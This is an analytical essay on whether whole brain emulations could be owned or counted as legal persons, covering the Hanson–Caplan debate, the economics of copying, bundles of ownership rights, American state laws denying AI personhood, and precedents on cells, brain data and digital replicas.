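# Free Workers or Property: The Legal and Economic Status of Emulated Minds

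## What an emulated worker is, and which rights over it could be owned

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to behave as that person would. It would have the person's memories, skills and temperament, and with robotic or virtual eyes and hands, it could do the person's job. Because it would also be software, whoever controlled the machine could store it, copy it a thousand times, run it faster or slower, or switch it off. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. If emulations ever went to work, the law would have to settle whether they owned themselves, worked under a debt for the cost of making them, or belonged to whoever ran them.

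Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described a world of emulated workers, which he calls "ems", in *If Uploads Come First* (1994) and *The Age of Em* (2016). He grants that ems could be enslaved but expects low wages to remove most of the profit in it. His colleague Bryan Caplan objected in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016) that makers of ems would copy the most "robot-like" people and use threats of pain to make the copies work. Hanson replied in *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that slavery hurts motivation in complex jobs, so investors would do about as well by lending to ems as by owning them. In a further post, Caplan (2016) still held that "a large majority of ems are likely to be effectively slaves", since their makers could pick docile people to copy and would meet little moral or legal resistance.

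### Scans, copies and saved states

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) outlines the process. Researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living animal. After the animal dies, they preserve its brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and image the slices under an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, people correct its mistakes, and modellers fit a computer model to the wiring and the recordings. The recorded data are the *scan*. Slicing destroys the brain. Hanson assumes that the first human scans would too, in which case the first volunteers would give up their biological lives.

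An emulation reproduces the workings of a person's brain, so a program that only imitates the person does not qualify. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could reproduce her style and opinions, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory that she never wrote down, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her would have the memory, or would know that it had none.

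A computer can save the state of a running emulation as data at any moment. Loading that data into a second machine creates a second worker, with the same memories up to that moment and a separate life afterwards. Each of the two is a *copy*, and all the copies descended from one scanned person form a *copy family* (Hanson says "clan"). A saved state that someone keeps for starting workers is a *template*. It need not be the original scan. An employer would rather train one emulation for the job, save it once it is good at the work, and start every worker from that state, which spreads the cost of training over all of them.

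Saved states also allow two operations that no human worker has undergone. In a *rollback*, the operator returns an emulation to an earlier state and it loses everything since. In a *restart*, the operator stops one copy and starts a fresh one from a template. Suppose a bookkeeper's template dates from Monday morning and she has worked until Friday. Rolling her back to that state and replacing her with a new copy from the template have the same result, a bookkeeper who remembers nothing after Monday morning. The operations differ only in how they are described, as one woman losing a week's memory or as one woman dying and another beginning. Hanson expects emulations themselves to come to favor the milder description, because those who think of an ended copy as like a drunken evening they can't remember will take more chances on copying and so become more numerous. A court might disagree,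 particularly if an owner had used the operation to break a worker's resistance.

An emulation's speed could also be adjusted. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation would be proportional to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. He thinks working emulations would typically run at about a thousand times human speed, experiencing about two years and nine months per calendar day. A retired or destitute emulation could live on very little by running at a thousandth of human speed, for a thousandth of the cost, though the world would seem to move a thousand times faster.

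### Why wages would fall

Making a copy of an emulation costs much less than running it. Someone reads out the emulation's state, transmits it and loads it, and the copy already has the original's education. Running the copy requires paying for a computer, power and cooling for as long as it thinks. Hanson estimates that hardware rent is about half of the total. This *running cost* corresponds to a human worker's spending on food and housing, and a wage that just covers it is a *subsistence wage*.

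Hanson argues that wages would fall towards the cost of running an emulation. In his example, someone offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about having copies. She will agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which here means that its wage covers some minimum standard of living. If the wage is well above that minimum, she will agree even when the copy has to borrow the price of its own hardware and repay it out of earnings. She keeps agreeing, and each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, until the wage drops to the lowest that she or any other capable emulation will accept. This can happen even if most emulations refuse to copy themselves on such terms, as long as a few accept, they don't conspire to hold wages up, and nobody stops them by force. In trades that no emulation has learned yet, copies could borrow to pay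 for the training. Hanson estimates that once about a thousand people's emulations compete for jobs, and engineers have found about a thousand useful adjustments to make to them, almost all wages would lie within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its supporting utilities.

This argument does not depend on the lawyer being free. An owner would also make copies for as long as a copy's labour sold for more than its running cost, which would push the price of that labour down to about the same level. Ownership changes who decides whether to make copies and who keeps any income left after running costs. Part of the disagreement with Caplan is whether that income is large enough to make owning worthwhile.

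Two assumptions about the rest of the world matter more. The first is that governments do not agree to limit copying. They might, though Hanson thinks a limit would need strong global coordination and a great deal of surveillance. The second is that no cheaper software can do the same work, because if it could, an emulation might not earn even its running cost. Hanson supposed in 2016 that other kinds of artificial intelligence would be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived, but that now looks unlikely.

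### How far the technology has got

Emulation of a human being is a long way off. The summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, by Zanichelli and colleagues, lists complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans*, with about 300 neurons, and the adult fruit fly, with about 140,000. Models built on the fly's diagram have successfully predicted neural responses in the circuits for feeding and grooming. No team has recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons in any animal; the nearest are about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. Reconstruction has become far cheaper, falling from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the worm to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish work, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.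 But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even at $100 each, reconstructing one would cost more than $8 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than a fish's. A human-scale model would then need one to three petabytes of memory and about ten billion billion calculations a second. Neuroscientists also don't know which biological details a faithful model has to include. The Allen Institute, a brain research centre where one of the scientists co-wrote the report, says human emulation is "likely a few decades away".

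### Nine rights

Ownership of a person consists of several powers that the law can assign separately. Hanson distinguishes control over someone's pain, actions and income, and calls the person a slave when somebody else owns all three. The list has to be longer for emulations because, unlike humans, they can be copied and exist only while a machine runs them.

The right to *run* an emulation is the right to start it from a scan or template and to keep it going. Even a free emulation would keep this right only while it paid rent. Hanson writes of copies that run out of money and face eviction from brain and body. The right to *stop* covers both pausing a worker, who loses time, and the far more serious act of erasing one, who loses everything. The right to *copy* includes the right to keep templates. The right to *edit* covers any change to the model itself, from the equivalent of a drug to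 larger alterations, although Hanson assumes that brains would remain too poorly understood for more than a limited set of tweaks. Rollback means stopping the present state and running an older one, so a law could forbid it by giving the rights to stop and to run to different parties. Mind theft is running and copying an emulation without its permission or its owner's.

The remaining powers were also part of slavery, but software changes some of them. The right to *inflict pain* is harder to police because, as Hanson points out, someone could torture an uploaded mind without leaving physical evidence. The rights to *direct the work* and to *take the income* stay much the same. The right to *sell* may concern a running worker, a template, or only a debt. Copying complicates the right to *prevent leaving*. An emulation leaves by sending its state to another machine, and if the old host keeps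 the file, the worker has left but is also still there. Freedom to quit would therefore be worth little without a right to make the old host erase its copy.

### Hanson's four packages

In 2016 Hanson sorted historical and present-day arrangements into four packages of rights. Under *full control*, the owner leaves the worker little say over actions or assets and forces particular tasks by threatening pain and often inflicting it. His examples are rowing a galley, digging silver and picking cotton. Under *mixed control*, the worker decides many details of the job, rarely suffers pain, and keeps some residual income or status, with which a slave might eventually buy freedom. Hanson finds this more common among domestic slaves, where slaves had good chances of sabotage or escape, and in jobs that call for judgement. Free people sell much the same package for short periods when they take an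 ordinary job, and the job becomes more like this kind of slavery as changing jobs gets harder.

Under *debt*, the worker owes a loan but otherwise mostly chooses their job, home and way of living, and the creditor or the state uses pain only in rare cases. A *debt-bound copy* is an emulation that is legally free but owes the cost of its own creation. Hanson considers sharecropping, in which the owner takes a percentage of earnings, and taxation similar to debt. Under *ransom*, the owner sells the rights back to the worker or the worker's associates, often in exchange for a debt that passes to someone better able to motivate and monitor the debtor.

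Hanson based the history behind this scheme on what he described as a quick review of the slavery literature, published on the blog Overcoming Bias. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, called some of the review's statements wrong and others open to dispute. These criticisms do not affect the packages, which are definitions. Hanson's moral view of them is more contestable. He thinks full control is the main reason to dislike slavery, and does not strongly object to the other packages when they result from free choice, but a copy makes no choice of its own before it exists.

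### Owners that only copies could have

A copy might belong to its original. In Hanson's scenario, an emulation approves the copying beforehand and must be ready to wake up in any of the resulting roles, whether the old job or a new one. Immediately afterward, two identical minds remember giving that approval. If the law made one the property of the other, ownership would depend only on which machine each woke up in. Hanson described a milder arrangement in 1994, in which the original keeps the house and the spouse while the copy starts from scratch, perhaps with a loan from the original.

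A copy family might hold some of the rights in common. Hanson suggests that some families would decide centrally how many copies to make, to control prices, so individual members would lose the freedom to copy themselves. Lenders might deal with the family as a whole, or refuse anyone whose fellow copy had defaulted on purpose. By 2016 he was treating the family as a unit of finance, legal liability and wage bargaining.

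Or a firm might own the template, the saved state from which copies are started. Caplan has the strong form in mind when he writes that humans would at first control which brains they copied and the circumstances in which the copies emerged. In a weaker form, the firm owns the template and the right to start copies from it, but every running copy is legally free.

Hanson's packages deal only with pain, actions and income. Extended to all nine rights, and to these other holders, they look like this:

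| Right | Free worker | Debt-bound copy | Mixed control | Full control | Original owns copy | Copy family shares rights | Firm holds template only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | worker, if it pays | worker, if it pays | owner | owner | original | family | firm starts copies; each then runs if it pays |
| Stop | worker | worker; lender on default | owner | owner | original | family | worker |
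| Copy | worker | worker, within loan terms | owner | owner | original | family | firm |
| Edit | worker | worker | owner | owner | original | worker, with family consent | firm, before the start |
| Inflict pain | nobody | state, in rare cases | owner, seldom | owner, often | original, if lawful | nobody | nobody |
| Direct the work | employer, by contract | employer, by contract | owner and worker | owner | original | worker, within family rules | employer, by contract |
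| Take the income | worker | lender first, then worker | owner; worker keeps a share | owner | original | family and worker | worker |
| Sell | nobody | lender, the debt only | owner | owner | original | nobody | firm, the template only |
| Prevent leaving | nobody | nobody, if it pays | owner | owner | original | nobody | nobody |

Ransom has no column because it moves a worker between columns, from either kind of control into debt or freedom. A legislature could also adopt only part of a column. For instance, it could ban pain and editing but still let an owner take the income.

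A firm that holds only the template can respect every right of the copies it starts and still have much of what an owner wants. Suppose a copy resigns on its second day. The firm can start another copy from the same saved state and offer it slightly different terms. The new copy is the same person with the same skills, but has not resigned. The firm loses a day or two of work, whereas the employer of a human who resigned would lose that person.

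## Would the law count an emulation as a person?

An emulation can legally resign only if a court would treat it as a person, and today a court probably would not. The treaties and constitutional clauses against slavery apply to persons, no legislature appears to have written a statute for emulations, and several American states have recently passed laws on artificial intelligence that would deny legal personhood to many emulations, perhaps all of them.

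### What the laws against slavery cover

The standard definition of slavery, from the League of Nations' Slavery Convention of 1926, is the status or condition of "a person" over whom someone exercises "any or all of the powers attaching to the right of ownership". According to the United Nations' notes on the *Slavery Convention*, a supplementary convention of 1956 and the International Criminal Court's statute of 1998 contain the same definition in substance.

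The definition of ownership is broad. It covers people who hold only some of an owner's powers, and the word "condition" lets courts apply it to those who treat others as property even where no law recognises the ownership. Australia's High Court read it that way in 2008, when it restored the convictions of Wei Tang, a Melbourne brothel owner who had held five Thai women. If an emulation were a person, a firm that could sell it, erase it or stop it from leaving would probably be holding a slave, whatever contract the two had signed. Otherwise the convention would not apply, however badly the firm behaved.

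The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) has more open wording. Article 4 provides that "no one" shall be held in slavery, and Article 6 gives "everyone" the right to recognition as a person before the law. Readers who already believe that an emulation is someone will think these words cover it. But Article 1 refers to "all human beings", who are "born free and equal", and the drafters had ordinary people in mind. The declaration is also not itself a binding treaty.

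The Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution (1865) provides that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime, "shall exist within the United States". It does not name the people it protects, so a lawyer could argue that it bans an institution and that an emulation need not first prove it is a person. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals made a similar argument on behalf of five orcas at SeaWorld, but a federal judge in San Diego dismissed the case in 2012 on the ground that only persons can be slaves. That was one trial judge's ruling, and an emulation, unlike an orca, might remember having been a free citizen, but the judge's reasoning would apply to software at least as easily as to an orca.

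Personhood does not guarantee freedom either. Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) cites the case of Amy, an enslaved woman whom federal prosecutors charged in 1859 under a law against "any person" stealing mail. Chief Justice Roger Taney held that Amy was a person for this purpose, though she remained her owner's property. He wrote that a slave "is a person, and also property." A court could likewise treat an emulation as both, convicting it of fraud and then returning it to its owner.

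### A volunteer dies and a program wakes

Suppose a widowed accountant with a house, a pension and two grown children volunteers for a destructive scan. In most American states, a person is legally dead once all functions of the entire brain have irreversibly stopped, and slicing her brain for the scan clearly meets that standard. Killing her this way would probably be illegal in most countries, even at her request. A doctor signs the death certificate, her pension stops, her executor pays her debts, and her children inherit the house.

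Some months later a technician starts the emulation. It remembers the children's birthdays, believes it is their mother, and wants the house back. To get the house, it would have to persuade a court that the accountant never really died, or that her death did not end her rights.

The closest thing to a precedent is the case of a missing person who returns after being declared dead. Donald Miller of Ohio disappeared in the 1980s, and a court declared him dead in 1994. When he returned and asked to have the ruling reversed, a probate judge refused in 2013, even though Miller was in the courtroom, because state law allowed only three years for such a change. Miller could at least show that the original finding was a mistake. The accountant's emulation could not, because her death certificate was correct and her children could produce her remains.

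A sympathetic judge might still accept that the program is her, on the evidence of its memories. But if the technician then starts a second copy from the same file, both copies remember buying the house, and neither has a better claim. They could share the house, but the pension fund agreed to support one accountant for one lifetime. The judge could favour whichever copy woke first, though the two were identical when they woke. Unless a statute picks out one copy or treats all of them as one claimant, continuity with the original can't settle who inherits once someone copies the file.

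A careful volunteer would try to avoid the question. Owners can already leave money in trust for a pet, with a human trustee who spends it on the animal. If courts allowed the same for software, the accountant could set aside money to keep her emulation running, out of her children's reach. But the trustee would control the spending, and so would have the right to run or stop the emulation.

### Five possible statuses

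Lawyers use "person" as a technical term. Under what Liebman calls the orthodox theory, a person is anything to which the law assigns rights or duties, and American law already counts companies and ships as persons. The theory allows an emulation to be a person, but only once a court or legislature assigns it rights or duties. The legal theorist Visa Kurki objects that the theory fits neither infants nor animals. On one account of rights, infants have none because they cannot make autonomous choices, yet the law counts them as persons. On the rival account, animals have rights because cruelty laws protect their interests, yet no American judge counts them as persons.

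Kurki instead treats personhood as a bundle of "incidents", none of which is necessary or sufficient alone. Some are active, such as the power to make contracts and liability to punishment. Others are passive: protection of life and liberty, standing to sue, owning property, and not being property. Amy could be tried for theft but had almost none of the passive protections. This theory suits emulations well because a legislature could grant them the incidents one at a time, just as it could split up an owner's powers.

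The accountant's emulation might count as a new person, like a newborn child. It would then have no claim to her house and no responsibility for her debts or crimes. Age limits for work and contracts run from birth, so without a special rule the emulation would be too young to take a job, despite having an experienced accountant's skills. Its citizenship would also be in doubt, because the Fourteenth Amendment gives citizenship to persons "born or naturalized" in the United States, and an emulation is not born. If each copy is a new person, a firm could also add ten thousand people to the population in an afternoon.

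A legal status like a company's would be easier to grant than a human's. Companies own property, sign contracts and are liable for the harm they cause, but cannot vote. Some scholars have proposed a similar status for AI systems that act on their own. But companies belong to shareholders, and nobody thinks a company is wronged when it is bought, sold or dissolved. An emulation with only a company's rights could sign its own employment contract and still belong to an investor.

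A third possibility is that the law could treat an emulation as a ward. Infants sue through guardians, and the Whanganui River, which New Zealand has recognised as a legal person, also needs people to speak for it. A guardian could take an emulation's torturer to court. But guardianship suits a mind that cannot speak for itself, and an emulated accountant could explain her own complaint. It would also be dangerous if the guardian worked for the firm that ran her.

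If the law does not count an emulation as a person, the emulation is a thing. Somebody owns the computer and somebody may own the data, but who owns the mind is a separate question. A legislature could still forbid cruelty to the emulation. Liebman notes that American states began passing such laws for animals in 1821, often to protect public morality and the owner's property. If an emulation had only this protection, its owner could not torture it but could still sell it.

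| Status | Closest precedent | Who gets the accountant's house? | Could someone own the emulation? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person as the volunteer | a missing person who returns | the emulation | no | two copies have the same claim |
| New person | a newborn child | her heirs | no | adults one day old, by the thousand |
| Company-like person | companies, ships | her heirs | yes | contracts without freedom |
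| Ward | infants, the Whanganui River | her heirs | no | the guardian may side with the operator |
| Thing | animals | her heirs | yes | nobody can sue on its behalf |

An unwilling emulation trying to move from the last row to a better one would probably start with habeas corpus, the procedure that makes a jailer justify a detention. Lawyers have tried it for chimpanzees and elephants, but courts in New York, Connecticut and Colorado all refused, most recently in 2025. Liebman lists the reasons American judges have given against animal personhood, including history, dictionary definitions and the intentions of the people who wrote constitutions. Some judges said that animals cannot bear legal duties. The argument about duties would help an emulation, which could keep a promise and understand a criminal charge, but the other reasons would count against it. Judges in these cases have also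 repeatedly said that legislatures should decide the question.

### Laws that deny personhood to artificial intelligence

American legislatures have begun to answer this question. According to the survey of bills in *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, legislators in twelve states have introduced measures since 2022 that deny AI systems personhood or consciousness, and four states have passed them (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee). The survey counts North Dakota even though, as Liebman points out, its lawmakers removed the prohibition before they passed the bill and enacted only a general definition of "person". The motives that the survey found include religious belief, fear that companies will blame their software for harm, and child safety, but none concerns copied human minds. Whether these laws cover an emulation therefore depends on wording that legislators chose for chatbots and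 rivers.

The Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) lists "artificial intelligence" and "inanimate objects" among the things that "shall not be granted personhood", but defines neither term. A lawyer for the accountant's emulation could argue that her intelligence is a copy of a natural one, which no engineer designed. The lawyer could also argue that a court recognising her as the same woman would be granting nothing, since she had been a person all along. The second argument is better, at least in Idaho. A judge would probably find the first strained, because in ordinary speech a mind that runs on a computer is an artificial one.

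Utah's legislators closed that gap. Under the Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), courts and other state bodies may neither grant personhood to the listed entities nor "recognize" it in them. The list begins with artificial intelligence, again undefined, and inanimate objects. It ends with any other member of "a taxonomic domain" that is not a human being, which the law defines as a member of *Homo sapiens*. The last item doesn't cover emulations, because software belongs to no domain of living things. So the outcome in Utah would depend on whether the first two items cover them, and on whether the law survives. The Nonhuman Rights Project, the group behind the elephant cases, challenges the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025).

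Tennessee leaves less room to count an emulation as a person. Its law became Public Chapter 781 in April 2026. According to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy, it excludes AI, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and every other kind of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. An emulation is a software program, so the exclusion would cover it. An earlier draft, described in Legilist's *SB 837*, would have defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*, but the Senate replaced it. The sponsors were concerned about robot chief executives, chatbots on ballots and deaths linked to AI companions, according to Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026). Because the law only defines a word in the code, the legislature could still pass a separate act that protected emulations by name.

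The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go furthest. It defines AI as any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" that produces its outputs by computational methods, a close description of an emulation. It would declare all such systems nonsentient "for all purposes" under state law, so the law would not recognize that an emulation could suffer. It would also void AI systems' marriages and bar them from holding property or serving as company directors. Anything they earned would belong to their owner, meaning the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating them, who would have a duty to supervise and control them. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026. The Missouri House has a bill with nearly the same definition of "owner" and the same declaration that AI systems are not sentient.

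A later legislature can repeal any law of this kind, and a Supreme Court ruling that emulations were persons under the federal Constitution would override state definitions. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) therefore goes too far in objecting that every such law closes the question permanently. But repeal would need a majority willing to act for beings who could not vote, and majorities so far have voted the other way. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2, though it stalled in the Senate, as HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports. The vote in Tennessee's House was 93 to 2.

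### The moral case for counting them

In *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposed that people assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Researchers who would give a living mouse a painkiller should give the emulated mouse a simulated one. For a human emulation, the rule would forbid torture and experiments without consent, and it is hard to see how it could permit ownership. Sandberg argued that if people protect a program that feels nothing, they lose some convenience, whereas if they fail to protect one that does feel, they may be torturing someone. With emulated workers, protecting programs that feel nothing would also mean that an owner lost whatever profit there was in owning them.

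In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman hold that mental states do not depend on the material a mind runs on. They argue that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it is able to give it. They doubt that consent would be enough, because one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. In an earlier paper, *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), they argued that a being that can multiply in minutes could overwhelm elections and welfare budgets if every copy had a vote and an income, so equal rights might require limits on copying. This is a serious objection to full personhood, but it does not support ownership, since a state can deny resident foreigners the vote without letting anyone buy them.

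Caplan thinks emulations wouldn't really be conscious. In that case, he says, they would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder, and the docile slaves he forecasts would be "a great outcome" for humans. Some experts on consciousness think it requires biology, and no experiment has settled the question. But this view is harder to defend for emulations than for chatbots. A chatbot can complain of pain because it was trained on human writing that contains such complaints. An emulation would complain because it was running the same pattern of activity as the volunteer's brain when she was hurt. Anyone who thinks the emulation feels nothing has to accept that the volunteer would have cried out in the same way without feeling pain.

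### Would enough people care?

Caplan's forecast could hold even if he is wrong about consciousness, as long as enough people share his view. He argues that most humans would not see emulations as human, so human legal systems wouldn't treat them as human either. He says empathy evolved to encourage cooperation between humans, which is why people have only mild sympathy for other mammals. In a July 2016 post, he predicted that people would have even less sympathy for emulations and would treat them more like characters in a videogame, because "the animal/machine divide mightily influences human feelings".

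Caplan's argument depends on people having little sympathy for emulations. He agrees that sympathy sways courts, and says that Americans would not invade and enslave Canada even if it were profitable. So if people came to feel for emulations what they feel for Canadians, his own theory would predict that emulations would be free. His evidence that people would not feel this way is thin. He cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which attitudes change at once when a character turns out to be a machine. A reader replied that fiction was very weak evidence, and that he had read a story in which a man felt terrible guilt after hurting a robot vacuum cleaner built to shriek. The reader also wondered whether people would really be harsh to machines that could beg for their lives and write to their representatives.

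In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson replied that the first scans would kill the people scanned, so either those people regard emulations as human and expect decent treatment, or someone kills them against their will. This is a good reply to the idea that nobody would regard emulations as people, but it does less to show how courts and voters would behave. Volunteers would be a self-selected few, and they could be wrong about what would happen to them. A dying patient might accept a bad bargain because the alternative was death.

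Hanson's choice between hopeful volunteers and murder victims also leaves out people who share Caplan's view that an emulation of them would be a clever program and not a person. A terminally ill man with this view might sell his brain for scanning, as others leave their bodies to a medical school, and give the money to his family. He would expect no decent treatment for the emulation because he would not believe there was anyone to treat. The emulation that woke would have his memories and presumably this belief, but it would have a strong reason to abandon the belief.

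Surveys suggest that public opinion is less hostile than Caplan supposes. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, questioned about 3,500 people in its nationally representative survey on Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience in 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38 percent supported legal rights for sentient AI. Hardly anyone would support them for videogame characters. But the question assumed sentience, which an owner would deny, and respondents gave up nothing by supporting a right in a survey. In the same year, 69 percent wanted a ban on sentient AI, so many respondents would rather prevent such beings from existing than live beside them. Both questions were about sentient AI in general, and people might feel more for a copy of someone they had known.

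Lawmakers' behaviour is mixed evidence on whether the law would count an emulation as a person. The sponsor of Oklahoma's bill told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. But *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, in the *California Law Review*, notes that the states that have denied personhood to AI have also declared embryos to be people. Their legislators grant personhood to a being that cannot speak or think, apparently because of where it comes from and what it may become. An emulation also comes from a human being, though from her brain rather than her body's cells, and it would not grow into one.

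The answer would depend heavily on who was emulated first. A well-known volunteer with money, lawyers and children who kept in touch with her would be hard to treat as a character in a game. If a company had bought a stranger's preserved brain, perhaps nobody outside the company would know he was running.

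## Who owns a brain scan and the right to run copies of it

A company that buys a preserved brain has bought only tissue. To put the person to work, it also needs the data from a scan of that tissue, the software that runs the data as a mind, and the running copy that results. Each could belong to someone different. A hospital might keep the brain while a research foundation holds the data, a software firm licenses out the emulator, and an employer rents the machine that runs the copy.

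Ownership is easier to settle for the emulation software than for a brain scan. People wrote the software, so copyright covers it like any other program, and it contains nobody's memories. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) tentatively recommend developing it as free, open-source code, provided that engineers can keep the computers that run emulations secure. If they can't, open code may be more dangerous, since anyone who stole a scan would already have the software to run it.

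Ownership of tissue, data and copies is harder to settle. The closest court cases involve people who found that others were profiting from their cells or holding recordings of their brains.

### Cells and brain recordings in court

In 1976 surgeons at the University of California, Los Angeles removed the spleen of John Moore, a leukemia patient. His doctor, David Golde, established a cell line from the tissue in 1979. According to Casebriefs, a site that summarises cases, the university applied for a patent on the line in 1981 and received it in 1984, with Golde and a researcher as the inventors, and two companies invested. Moore alleged that Golde had hidden the research from him until 1983, and sued for conversion, which means treating someone else's property as one's own.

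In *John Moore v. Regents of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court rejected Moore's conversion claim against every defendant and did not let him amend it. The court allowed him to sue Golde for breaching his duty to a patient and failing to obtain informed consent, and gave him a chance to rewrite those claims against the other defendants. The majority worried that a property right in cells would make every later user liable, including researchers who had obtained them in good faith. By that reasoning, a volunteer deceived by a scanning firm could sue the firm, but she would have little hope against a stranger who had bought her template in good faith.

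The majority also held that the patented cell line was distinct from the cells in Moore's body and was the product of the inventors' work. The inventors got their patent because of that difference. The argument is much weaker for a scan, because an emulation is valuable because it matches the volunteer.

Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from Henrietta Lacks without her knowledge in 1951, and she died of cervical cancer later that year (GBH, 2023). Her cells, known as HeLa, kept dividing in the laboratory, and researchers have been copying them ever since. Johns Hopkins says it never sold or profited from the cell lines, though many companies have patented ways of using them (Fortune, 2026). Lacks's estate sued several companies for unjust enrichment, the claim that someone has kept a gain that in fairness belongs to another. In one complaint, the estate accuses the drug company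 Ultragenyx of using her cells as a "factory" for gene therapies, according to Fierce Pharma's *Novartis settles 18-month-old lawsuit from estate of Baltimore woman*.

Thermo Fisher settled in 2023 and Novartis in February 2026, both on confidential terms. Seeger Weiss, one of the estate's law firms, says Viatris has also settled and the Ultragenyx suit is still active. The settlements set no precedent and leave open whether the estate would have won. The usual remedy for unjust enrichment is money, so heirs with a similar claim over a brain scan might collect some of what a copy earned but still be unable to stop a company from running it.

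The closest ruling on brain data came from Chile, which amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for the amendment, bought an Emotiv headset that records electrical activity through the scalp. He complained that he couldn't export his recordings without a paid licence and that the company kept users' data for research. Emotiv answered that it made the data anonymous. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told health and customs officials to examine the device. A court that followed this ruling could order a firm to delete a brain scan, whatever the firm had spent on it. But the subject of a destructive scan would no longer be alive to bring the case.

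### Laws on digital replicas

*Courts and Legislators Address the Right of Publicity* (Chauvet and Jarquin, 2024) describes how AI tools let anyone who types a prompt impersonate a person's voice or image. Several American states have responded. Tennessee extended its publicity law to simulated voices in 2024. A California law, in force since 2025, comes closer to emulated labour because it covers contracts that let an employer use a digital replica for work the person would otherwise have done in person. The law voids such a clause if it doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

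Another California statute lets heirs object to certain replicas of a dead person for seventy years after the death. It covers only people whose voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died, which excludes most people.

The larger gap is that these laws protect only how a person looks and sounds. A firm could run a copy of the accountant with a different face and voice, and still use her training, judgement and memory of thirty years of tax law, without making a replica as any of these statutes defines it.

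### What each claimant would get

The accountant's position is strongest while she is alive and can decide who gets her brain and on what terms. American states have laws that let adults donate their bodies, and organisations that freeze the dead in the hope of reviving them rely on these laws. Hanson wrote in 1994 that many early uploads might be patients of these organisations, and suggested that patients consider granting explicit permission. That is good advice, because a gift of tissue for research does not settle whether the recipient may run the mind recorded in it. Once a destructive scan has killed the accountant, she can't sue, and her wishes count only if she put them in a contract or will that someone else is willing to enforce.

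The accountant's heirs could probably not undo her gift. Orville Richardson of Iowa signed up with Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, but his siblings buried him when he died in 2009. An Iowa appeals court ruled for Alcor in 2010, and the family had to permit an exhumation. The accountant's heirs would inherit unpaid fees, the copyright in her diaries, and any rights her contract reserved for her. If the law counted emulations as things and the contract left her the title to her own emulation, her children could inherit it.

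The scanning firm would hold the file, which is the most useful position while the law is unclear. In *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, the law professors Marinotti and Lubin (2021) examine the television comedy *Upload*, in which a company runs the minds of the dead. They conclude that present copyright and contract law could let such a company own its uploads' work, bind them forever to its terms of service, and delete them when a living customer stopped paying. The hero accepts the terms on a hospital gurney while dying. California courts void a take-it-or-leave-it contract only if its terms are harsh or one-sided as well as forced on the weaker party, and Marinotti and Lubin argue that a court would see no harshness in the treatment of a non-person. This is doubtful, because the hero was a person when he signed, and California courts judge a contract's fairness as of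 the time the parties made it.

They are also too quick to conclude that the firm would own the uploads' creative work. As they note, the United States Copyright Office registers only works by human beings, whereas a court in Shenzhen gave Tencent the rights to articles that its software wrote. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, a federal appeals court upheld the American rule in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* but left open how much human input a work needs. In the United States, a novel by an emulation that did not count as human might therefore belong to nobody, which would give the emulation's owner a financial reason to argue that it was human.

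An investor in a scanning firm would get whatever the firm could pledge or sell. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data were its main asset, and a nonprofit led by one of its founders bought the business for $305 million. A bankruptcy court could sell a library of scans in the same way, to a buyer the volunteers had never met.

The copies themselves would have no claim unless the law counted them as persons. If it did, most of the other claims would have to give way, because nobody can own a person. Even then, a law might protect only the running copies and let the firm keep the templates it copies them from.

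### Copyright, patents and secrecy

Copyright requires originality, and an accurate brain scan has none. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that a company's painstaking digital models of Toyota vehicles were not original because they only reproduced the vehicles. By the same reasoning, a scanning firm's claim gets weaker as its scans become more accurate. The volunteer can't easily claim copyright either, because she did not create her brain. The firm might have a stronger claim to a template that it had heavily trained or edited, though training a worker is not normally authorship.

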